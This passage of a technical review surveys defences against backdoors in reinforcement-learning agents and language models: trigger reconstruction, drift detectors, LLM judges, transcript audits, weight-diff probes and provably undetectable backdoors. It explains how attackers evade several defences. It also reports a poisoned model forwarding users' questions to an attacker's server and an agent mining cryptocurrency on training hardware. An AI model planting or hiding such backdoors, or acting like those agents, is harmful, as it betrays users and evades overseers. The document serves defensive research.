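| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct normal observations, recovered 95 to 100 percent under the same four attacks. But the task doesn't show whether either method preserves the information a policy needs. The agent can only maintain or degrade the service, and degrading it brings a penalty, so maintaining it appears to be right in every state. A program that replaced every observation with the average would probably have done as well.

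Tests on Atari games have given different estimates of how much information is lost in projection. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that projection cut a policy's clean score on Breakout from 445 to 212. Chen, Chin and colleagues used shorter games and measured a loss of only about 6 percent. Projection may also fail to remove naturally occurring triggers, since a pattern that belongs to the clean data may lie well inside the clean subspace.

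### Predicting the clean state

*Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that replaces suspicious observations with predictions. The defender runs the agent without triggers, records 50,000 steps and trains a network to predict the next state from the previous state and action. During use, a program compares each observation with the prediction. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the policy receives the prediction instead.

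A slightly wrong prediction can lead a policy to a very different action. The researchers therefore trained the network to minimize the difference between the actions the policy takes on the predicted and real states, as well as the difference between the states. For one policy, this increased the average state error from 0.17 to 0.31 but reduced the average action difference from 0.35 to 0.08.

In tests on two backdoored policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, showing the trigger for two steps in every 20 cut the scores from 1,523 and 2,994 to 112 and 64. The defence raised them to 1,341 and 3,085. A longer trigger would be harder to handle, because the defence would have to base each new prediction on its earlier ones.

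The defence detects triggers that break the task's normal dynamics. It would probably miss triggers that consist of an opponent's legal moves or a pattern the environment can produce by itself.

### Reconstructing the trigger and repairing the policy

*PolicyCleanse* (2022) describes a defence against backdoors in agents that play two-player games. A second agent learns by trial and error which moves make the suspect agent lose reward. If it finds a sequence of moves that works reliably, the defender trains the suspect agent further until the sequence no longer affects it. The search found no triggers in clean agents, and the repair worked better than the fine-tuning suggested in *BACKDOORL*.

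BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) also reconstruct a trigger and then fine-tune the policy. According to Chen, Chin and colleagues, BIRD removes neurons that are sensitive to the backdoor, while SHINE reconstructs patches in the image and retrains the policy to ignore them. Both need access to the policy's weights, and BIRD also needs clean data.

Vyas and colleagues tried both defences on policies poisoned with TrojDRL and on policies whose weights they had edited. The table shows the average scores after each repair, with the trigger present. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21.

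| Game | SHINE, TrojDRL | SHINE, edited weights | BIRD, TrojDRL | BIRD, edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

Keeping the poisoned rewards within the normal range also weakens BIRD and SHINE. Yu and colleagues found that BIRD restored 88 percent of the performance lost to ordinary attacks and SHINE restored 107 percent, where 100 percent means a return to the clean level. Under an attack with bounded rewards, BIRD restored 64 percent and SHINE 72 percent. Chen, Chin and colleagues couldn't reproduce SHINE's published performance, even with the official code and help from its first author, so its results may depend on details of the set-up.

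Further training can't remove a hard-coded backdoor, because the backdoor isn't in the network's weights. It may also fail if the defender is still using a corrupted training library.

### Searching for inputs that make the agent fail

Plan2Cleanse treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. The defender needs a simulator and must be able to run the agent, but doesn't need its weights or clean data. For a sequence of inputs $a_1,\dots,a_T$, such as an opponent's moves, the score is the agent's discounted loss,

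$$Q(a_{1:T}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible input sequences. At each step it either tries a random new input or picks one close to the most damaging input so far. It simulates the agent's response, then credits the resulting loss to the inputs that led there, so that later searches concentrate on the most damaging branches. Finally, it replays the worst sequences to check that they cause the failure reliably. A humanoid robot counts as failing if it falls over, and a four-legged robot if its loss is far outside the range that 500 random sequences produce.

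Chen, Chin and colleagues ran 500 searches with each method, allowing up to 1,000 episodes per search. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one trigger. None of the full Plan2Cleanse searches on clean agents found a trigger.

| Backdoored agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
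| Mobile network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The original PolicyCleanse experiments reached about 80 percent on the humanoid with 3,000 episodes, so part of the gap reflects the smaller budget.

The defender can also use the triggers it has found to protect the agent during play. When an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, the program simulates several responses and picks the best one. This raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7 to 53.3 percent, above the clean agent's 47.0 percent. The four-legged robot won 31.3 percent of the time with this defense, compared with 40.3 percent after repair with PolicyCleanse. Each replaced decision took about 2,000 simulated steps.

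For Atari images, the program divides the screen into 49 squares and looks for one that changes the agent's action when painted over. In the detection test, about a tenth of the images already contained the trigger, so this version of the method doesn't have to discover the trigger without examples.

Plan2Cleanse can miss rare triggers, and its usual score detects only those that reduce the agent's reward. It could miss the Bitcoin agent's target action, because going short for one day loses little money on average and sometimes makes a profit. Chen, Chin and colleagues suggest that defenders can define the unwanted behaviour themselves. A trading firm could search for small changes in the input that switch the agent from fully long to fully short, regardless of profit.

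### Watching the network and its actions

A trigger that looks like an ordinary observation may still produce unusual activity inside the network. In 2024, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis proposed a detector that learns normal patterns of neuron activation from clean data and flags departures from them while the agent is running. It needs access to the network's internals and does not correct the agent's action. It would probably miss a hard-coded backdoor whose second policy runs outside the monitored network. An attacker might also train the backdoor to keep neuron activity within its normal range.

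BehaviorGuard examines only the probabilities of the policy's actions. From clean runs, the defender calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. At each step $t$, a program works out how many standard deviations the current probability $p_{t,k}$ lies from its mean:

$$z_{t,k} = (p_{t,k} - \mu_k)/(\sigma_k + \epsilon).$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The drift is half the sum of the squares of these distances over all $K$ possible actions:

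$$\text{drift}_t = \frac{z_{t,1}^2 + z_{t,2}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2}{2}.$$

Suppose a trading policy sells, holds and buys with average probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities change to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the drift is 1. If a trigger makes the policy certain to sell, the probabilities move by 8, 5 and 3 standard deviations, and the drift is (64 + 25 + 9)/2 = 49.

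The detector judges a whole run by combining the average drift with the share of steps whose drift is unusual. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5 percent of clean runs cause a false alarm. For three two-player games, Yu and colleagues added a measure of how quickly the pattern of drift changes. This version caught 88 to 92 percent of triggered episodes, with false alarms in 1 percent of clean ones. Without the added measure, the detector caught 45 to 52 percent.

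Yu and colleagues also found that backdoored policies choose actions somewhat differently from clean policies even when no trigger is present. A buyer could use this difference to detect a backdoor only if they had a clean policy for comparison, and a hard-coded backdoor would not produce the difference.

BehaviorGuard can also correct the agent's actions. If the drift at a single step exceeds its own 95th percentile five times in a row, it starts replacing each action with a probability of one half, using the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. On Breakout, this raised the score with the trigger present from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the policy without a trigger or defence. It also restored full performance under the bounded-reward attack, since the method doesn't use rewards. But a trigger that lasts fewer than five steps would usually end before the correction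 begins.

### Attackers who know the defence

In most of these experiments, the attackers did not try to avoid the defence. Chen, Gong and colleagues leave open whether someone could plant a backdoor that their prediction network misses, and Yu and colleagues leave attackers who minimize drift to future work. The triggers that changed the mobile-network measurements without restriction show how an informed attacker could defeat projection.

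*PolicyGuard* includes a test with informed attackers. The defender collects 20,000 clean episodes from the suspect agent and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The uncertainty is low for state-action combinations that resemble the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones. Because the model needs complete episodes, the program completes the current episode with endings from recorded runs and averages the middle half of the resulting uncertainties.

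On Breakout, this method caught 80 percent of the steps triggered by the inception attack and raised false alarms on 10 percent of clean steps. If the trigger appeared in one of every 1,000 steps, only about one alarm in 120 would be real.

The informed attackers adjusted their target actions in two games for two players until the model's uncertainty matched its normal level. At the usual poisoning rate of 20 percent, the backdoor failed. Above 40 percent, it became more effective, but the agent played worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above normal. This is good evidence that one way of adapting doesn't work well, but an attacker whose target action is already common in normal behavior, such as selling shares, might succeed more easily.

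### When a changing market looks like a backdoor

None of these experiments used trading data, where ordinary changes could cause many false alarms. Suppose the trading policy in the drift example moves from a calm market to a falling one and correctly changes its probabilities to 0.8 for selling and 0.1 each for holding and buying. Its drift is then 28, more than half the 49 that the trigger caused. A falling market can last for weeks, so false alarms would cluster, whereas five in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 10 million if clean steps crossed the threshold independently 5 percent of the time. BehaviorGuard would then start replacing good decisions with the most common action on, say, the 37th day of earlier runs, regardless of the current market.

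Predicting the clean state is also harder in a market. If daily price changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percent, and the best prediction is no change, a threshold that accepts 99 percent of ordinary days would be about 7.7 percent. An attacker could use any smaller price change as a trigger without detection. Projection can erase useful information, such as the price difference that a policy trades on when two related shares briefly move apart.

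A firm could recalibrate its defence on recent data, but those data might contain the trigger. When Uddin and colleagues estimated the clean subspace from data that were 10 percent triggered, the return recovered under the BadRL attack fell from 99.9 percent to zero.

A trading firm could run several policies trained on trusted data alongside the suspect one to help distinguish a backdoor trigger from a change in the market. A market change should affect most of the policies, while a trigger should affect only the suspect one. The firm would first have to measure how often clean policies disagree with one another, because they can also react differently to conditions they have never seen.

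## Finding backdoors in language models

The defences for game-playing policies mostly rely on learning what a normal observation or action looks like. This is much harder with text, because almost every prompt is new. A language-model developer can instead look for signs of poisoning in the training data, in the answers the model writes during training, and in the finished model's weights and internal activity. Researchers have tested most of these checks on backdoors from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so there is less evidence that they work on backdoors from reinforcement learning.

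### Screening preferences and prompts

A simple way to screen preference data is to score every pair with a reward model and flag unusual scores. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two versions of this on poisoned comparisons for image generators. The first flagged pairs whose preferred image had a low score, and the second flagged pairs whose preferred image scored too little above the rejected one. When set to flag 5 percent of clean pairs, the first caught 8.6 percent of the poisoned pairs and the second caught 4.5 percent, which is slightly worse than chance. In a dataset of 42,500 pairs with 1 percent poison, the first version would flag about 37 poisoned pairs and 2,100 clean ones.

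Flipped labels on text may be easier to detect. Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B reward model matched the honest labels on 73.3 percent of test pairs that contained the trigger. If a developer discarded every pair where such a model's choice differed from the label, about 73 percent of the flipped pairs would be removed, leaving about 57 of the 212 poisoned conversations that made the reward model favour harmful answers. The developer would also lose about 27 percent of the honest pairs, or more than 11,000, and would need a clean reward model to begin with.

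*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that review each other's choice of training data. With 40 percent noise in the labels, this raised scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. The method is suited to random errors because two models are unlikely to learn the same ones.

Comparing reward models trained on random halves of the preference data may miss a backdoor, because both halves have about the same poisoning rate and both models may learn to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present. Splitting the data by supplier should work better. A reward model that never trained on the attacker's data would still prefer the safe answers, so it would often disagree with the attacker's labels. The developer wouldn't need to know the trigger, because the pairs where they disagree would already contain it. This is only a prediction from how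 reward models learn.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues trace bad labels to the people who supplied them. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons while learning how far to trust each annotator. It is designed for annotators who are systematically wrong, but an attacker planting a backdoor can label most pairs honestly. If honest annotators disagree with a clean reward model on 27 percent of pairs, an annotator who flips one label in ten would disagree on about 31 percent. Ordinary differences between annotators could hide that gap.

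*SAFER* (2025) examines preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. A developer could use these features to find problematic preference pairs, though a trigger that occurs in only a few hundred pairs may be too rare for the autoencoder to learn a separate feature for it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers have to screen prompts. A content filter that caught 95 percent of the harmful requests used by Guo and colleagues would leave 10 of the 200 poisoned prompts. But the attack depends on the number of poisoned prompts rather than their share of the training data, so an attacker who expected the filter could submit 4,000 to get about 200 through.

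Prompt screening would miss the attack in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* entirely, because the poison is in the earlier SFT data.

### Checking answers from other participants

In decentralised GRPO, a dishonest participant can send other participants correct answers that also contain unwanted text. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences against this.

The first check works only if all participants have the same model. Each participant runs an incoming answer through its own copy to check whether the model could have written it. In these experiments, the models chose every token from the 50 most probable ones, so an honest answer can't contain any other token. This check stopped the attacks that planted an irrelevant phrase or the attacker's code library, but not the one that planted the false equation 2 + 2 = 5, probably because 5 is among the 50 most probable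 tokens at that point.

The second defence uses a separate language model, Qwen2.5 14B, as a judge. The judge criticises each answer, then accepts or rejects it. A rejected answer gets a reward of zero even if its result is correct. This defence also stopped the phrase and the code library from spreading, but the false equation spread for about 50 training steps before the honest models unlearned it.

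The researchers also tried other judges. The table shows the share of answers that each one accepted.

| Judge | Planted phrase | False equation | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, with written criticism | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14B, decision only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 7B, with written criticism | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32B, with written criticism | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The judge that caught the planted phrase most reliably also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. The 32B judge often failed to mention the phrase, and Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions. Using the model being trained as its own judge also failed. GRPO rewarded the model for correct answers but never for correct judgments, so it learned to accept everything.

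A strict judge can still work if poisoned answers compete with honest ones. With the 14B judge, a correct honest answer earns 0.75 on average, and a correct answer with the phrase earns 0.04. Answers with the phrase therefore earn less than honest answers as long as more than about 5 percent of the honest answers are correct.

The false-equation attack avoids this competition because the attacker chooses the prompts and writes all the answers to them. If all 12 answers in a group are poisoned and the judge has a 1.54 percent chance of accepting each, it accepts at least one in 17 percent of groups. When it accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of 3.3, which may explain why the equation spread at first.

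Neither defence stopped the attack that makes answers needlessly long. The attacker has the shared model answer each question 80 times and submits the longest of the answers with the highest reward. The model did generate every token in these answers, so they pass the probability check. Their reasoning is also correct, so the judge has little reason to reject them. An honest participant could have produced any one of these answers by chance, but wouldn't submit such a long one every time.

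A limit on length would reduce the damage but could cut off honest solutions to hard problems. Blagoev and colleagues also suggest that participants share the random seeds behind their answers, so others can reproduce each answer exactly. Someone other than the participants would have to assign the seeds, since an attacker might otherwise try 80 and keep the longest result.

The abstract of *Hail to the Thief* says the defences prevent every attack except the one on length. But only the judge prevents the false-equation attack, and only after about 50 steps. The attackers also did not try to fool the judge.

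If a laboratory's model wrote all its own answers, the probability check would accept all of them, including harmful answers to poisoned prompts. A judge could reject the harmful answers if it checked for harmful content as well as mistakes.

### Auditing the transcripts

Reinforcement learning can leave a record of everything the model does, including its calls to outside servers. Lai and colleagues audited a training run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly sent users' questions to the attacker's server. They first used Llama Guard 3, a classifier for toxic and harmful content. It flagged 13 of 409 sampled transcripts, but none because of a planted call, since asking for the answer to a mathematics question isn't harmful in the sense that Llama Guard tests for.

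They then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 transcripts, one of which contained a planted call. Its precision was 4.5 percent, but with so few flags, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at about 0.1 to 23 percent.

Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch the attack, but their best instructions already told the auditor to flag requests to outside addresses that weren't part of the task. The auditor found one transcript with a planted call and raised 21 false alarms. They don't report how many of the sampled transcripts contained a planted call, so it is unclear what share the auditor missed.

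They didn't test a detector built for this kind of attack. A simple one could ignore the text and count how often the model contacts each outside address. When 98 percent of answers call the same unfamiliar server, that server would top the list. Lai and colleagues describe a real incident that supports this approach. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a connection to an outside machine and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The training monitors missed it, but the cloud firewall raised an alert. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be harder to spot because it would make far fewer calls.

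### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who receives a finished model may have neither its training data nor a clean version for comparison. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender in this position could find the trigger if they had only the weights and knew what behaviour to look for. They fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

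Three of the tested methods use gradients to search for text that makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. They found general jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety training without using the backdoor, but never recovered a planted trigger.

A simpler method found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. It adds each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the model misbehaves. But Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list, and they placed each candidate where the trigger had been in training. If the trigger were a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000, a random list of 24,000 tokens would have only a 19 percent chance of containing it. Testing the whole vocabulary would require about 19 million answers for each position in the prompt, and there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

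A trigger can be a topic instead of a fixed string. In *ToxScreen*, one group of models responds whenever the prompt concerns a particular famous person. A search that fails to find the trigger can still be useful, because the poisoned models were often unusually easy to jailbreak.

A gradient search has a clearer target if the backdoor always produces the same reply. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) planted backdoors that gave a fixed reply only when the prompt contained every string in a chosen set. Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing search method, to look for likely triggers based on that reply, then tested them on the backdoored model and trained a second model on the results to predict when the backdoor would fire.

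With one or two strings in the set, this took no more examples than training with perfect knowledge of the trigger. With three to eight, it took about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to know the planted reply. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has no single reply to search for, which may help explain why the gradient methods failed in *ToxScreen*.

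### Reading weights and internal activity

A probe uses a model's internal activity, usually a weighted sum of it, to predict what the model is about to do. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that probes have detected when a model with a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor was about to misbehave. To build such a probe, the defender needs a guess about the behaviour.

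A defender who has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. The method *Watch the Weights* subtracts the original weights from the new ones and finds the directions in which each layer's output changed most. During use, a program compares the model's internal activity $h$ with each direction $u$:

$$\cos(h,u) = \frac{h\cdot u}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

The defence raises an alarm if the similarity is far outside the range for ordinary prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that, in the best case, it stopped 100 percent of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary ones. The tests included models poisoned through RLHF, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a defence can work on backdoors from reinforcement learning. However, it can detect a backdoor only once someone uses the trigger.

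Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translated the changed directions into words, so that an auditor could look for a backdoor before the model is in use. Their "lens" is a matrix that estimates how a change inside the network affects the words the model writes. They tested five kinds of backdoor, in 12 versions, on a 4B Qwen model. In 11 of the 12, the best method listed a word that named the backdoor among its first ten. An auditor, unlike the researchers, would not know which word to look for and would have to recognise it among unrelated ones.

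They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method had seemed to find the trigger in some of the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The method had detected that the model had learned to recognize the trigger, which doesn't show that the trigger activates a backdoor.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from some of these methods by penalising the model during fine-tuning for behaving differently from the original on clean prompts. This defeated methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text, but weight comparisons still worked. Reordering the neurons defeated weight comparisons but not the other methods. If two neurons swap places along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but subtracting the original weights gives a misleading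 result. No single method withstood both tricks. However, an attacker who can only poison the data can't reorder the finished model's neurons.

### Training a model to distrust its prompt

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) trains the suspect model itself to look for triggers. It defends against backdoors that insert a false step into the model's written reasoning, such as multiplying a correct result by another number. The final answer follows from the false step, so checking the answer against the reasoning does not reveal the backdoor.

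A clean model first writes example responses in which it points out a suspicious phrase, says it will ignore the phrase and solves the problem normally. SFT trains the suspect model to imitate both these examples and normal responses to clean prompts. DPO then teaches it to prefer good responses over ones that follow the backdoor or raise a false alarm. After SFT alone, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 13.4 percent of clean prompts, and its accuracy on clean prompts fell from 93.9 to 76.5 percent. After DPO, it flagged 1 percent and its accuracy was 91.7 percent.

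Truong and Le tested the defence on three models with backdoors from supervised fine-tuning. It reduced the share of triggered answers containing the false step from between 84 and 99 percent to less than 1 percent. The models identified the trigger in 79 to 99 percent of cases, so they sometimes avoided the false step without identifying the trigger.

It is less clear how well this method works on unfamiliar triggers. Truong and Le say that the two test triggers didn't appear in the defensive training, but they also give both as examples of the kinds of trigger used there. They didn't test triggers that depend on a prompt's topic or meaning. The stock instruction that Lai and colleagues used as a trigger would also be difficult for this method, because many clean prompts contain it.

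The table shows how the backdoors in each test entered the model.

| Method | What the defender needs | Origin of the tested backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidate triggers, Hughes and colleagues | Weights and a list that includes the trigger | SFT |
| Piccolo, tested by Kaneko | Weights and the planted reply | SFT |
| Probes for sleeper agents | Internal activity and a guess about the behaviour | SFT |
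| *Watch the Weights* | The original model and ordinary prompts | SFT and RLHF |
| Changed directions as words, Petrowitsch and colleagues | The original model | SFT |
| Critical-CoT, Truong and Le | The ability to train the model further | SFT, and poisoned examples in the prompt |

Detection methods that work well on SFT backdoors may not work as well on RLVR backdoors, because RLVR strengthens harmful answers that the model already gives occasionally instead of teaching it a particular reply.

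### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In some cases, detecting a backdoor is provably infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to reverse any decision by slightly changing the application.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier reverses the original's decision if small details of the application contain a valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. To find even one application on which the two classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier, but only if the bank can't look inside it, because someone who read the program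 could find the signature check, as with a hard-coded backdoor in a game-playing policy.

The second construction stays hidden even from a defender who sees the weights and the training data. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. For every efficient test $D$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

$$\big\lvert \Pr[D(h)=1] - \Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] \big\rvert \le \text{negl}(\lambda),$$

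where the right-hand side shrinks faster than any power of $1/\lambda$ as the security setting $\lambda$ grows. Any efficient test therefore raises almost exactly as many alarms on clean classifiers as on backdoored ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, both of which rely on randomly chosen features. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Distinguishing these from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof doesn't cover language models or reinforcement learning. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but did so by writing them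 directly into the weights.

Kaneko proves that an attacker who controls only the labels of poisoned data can't get the same protection. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a labelled sample $S$, and a test $B$ reads off whether the backdoor fires. The trained model then provides a trigger detector,

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).$$

If a backdoor fires on 92 percent of triggers and 4 percent of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, then using it as a trigger detector gives the wrong answer 6 percent of the time. A defender with an equally large labelled sample could run the same training and get an equally good detector. If the rule that separates triggers from other inputs is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't plant it through the labels either.

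Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on one number in a secret position, and the hard one combined all 16 using secret weights. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with an accuracy of 86 to 94 percent, and the defender's models predicted it with an accuracy of 85 to 93 percent. On the hard rule, both sets of models did no better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorized most of the training examples.

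The theorem also covers poisoned preferences in RLHF, but the experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which might be available after an attack but usually aren't before one.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could also check the training process by supplying the random numbers it uses and requiring proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. This would prevent their second attack, but a company that ran the agreed algorithm on poisoned data would still pass the check.

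Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They illustrate the idea with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, so that results wrap around like hours on a clock, but gives wrong results for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

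$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The random number cancels, since $(x+u)+(y-u)=x+y$. If the three calls fail independently, they are all correct 61 percent of the time. With 101 random choices of $u$, the majority result is right about 99 percent of the time. The user never asks $P$ to add $x$ and $y$ directly, so it doesn't matter if $P$ gets that sum wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or assume anything about how the model was trained. But the method requires a known rule for combining the answers to random questions into the answer to the original one. Ordinary language has no such general rule, so these proofs don't give developers a way to clean a language model.
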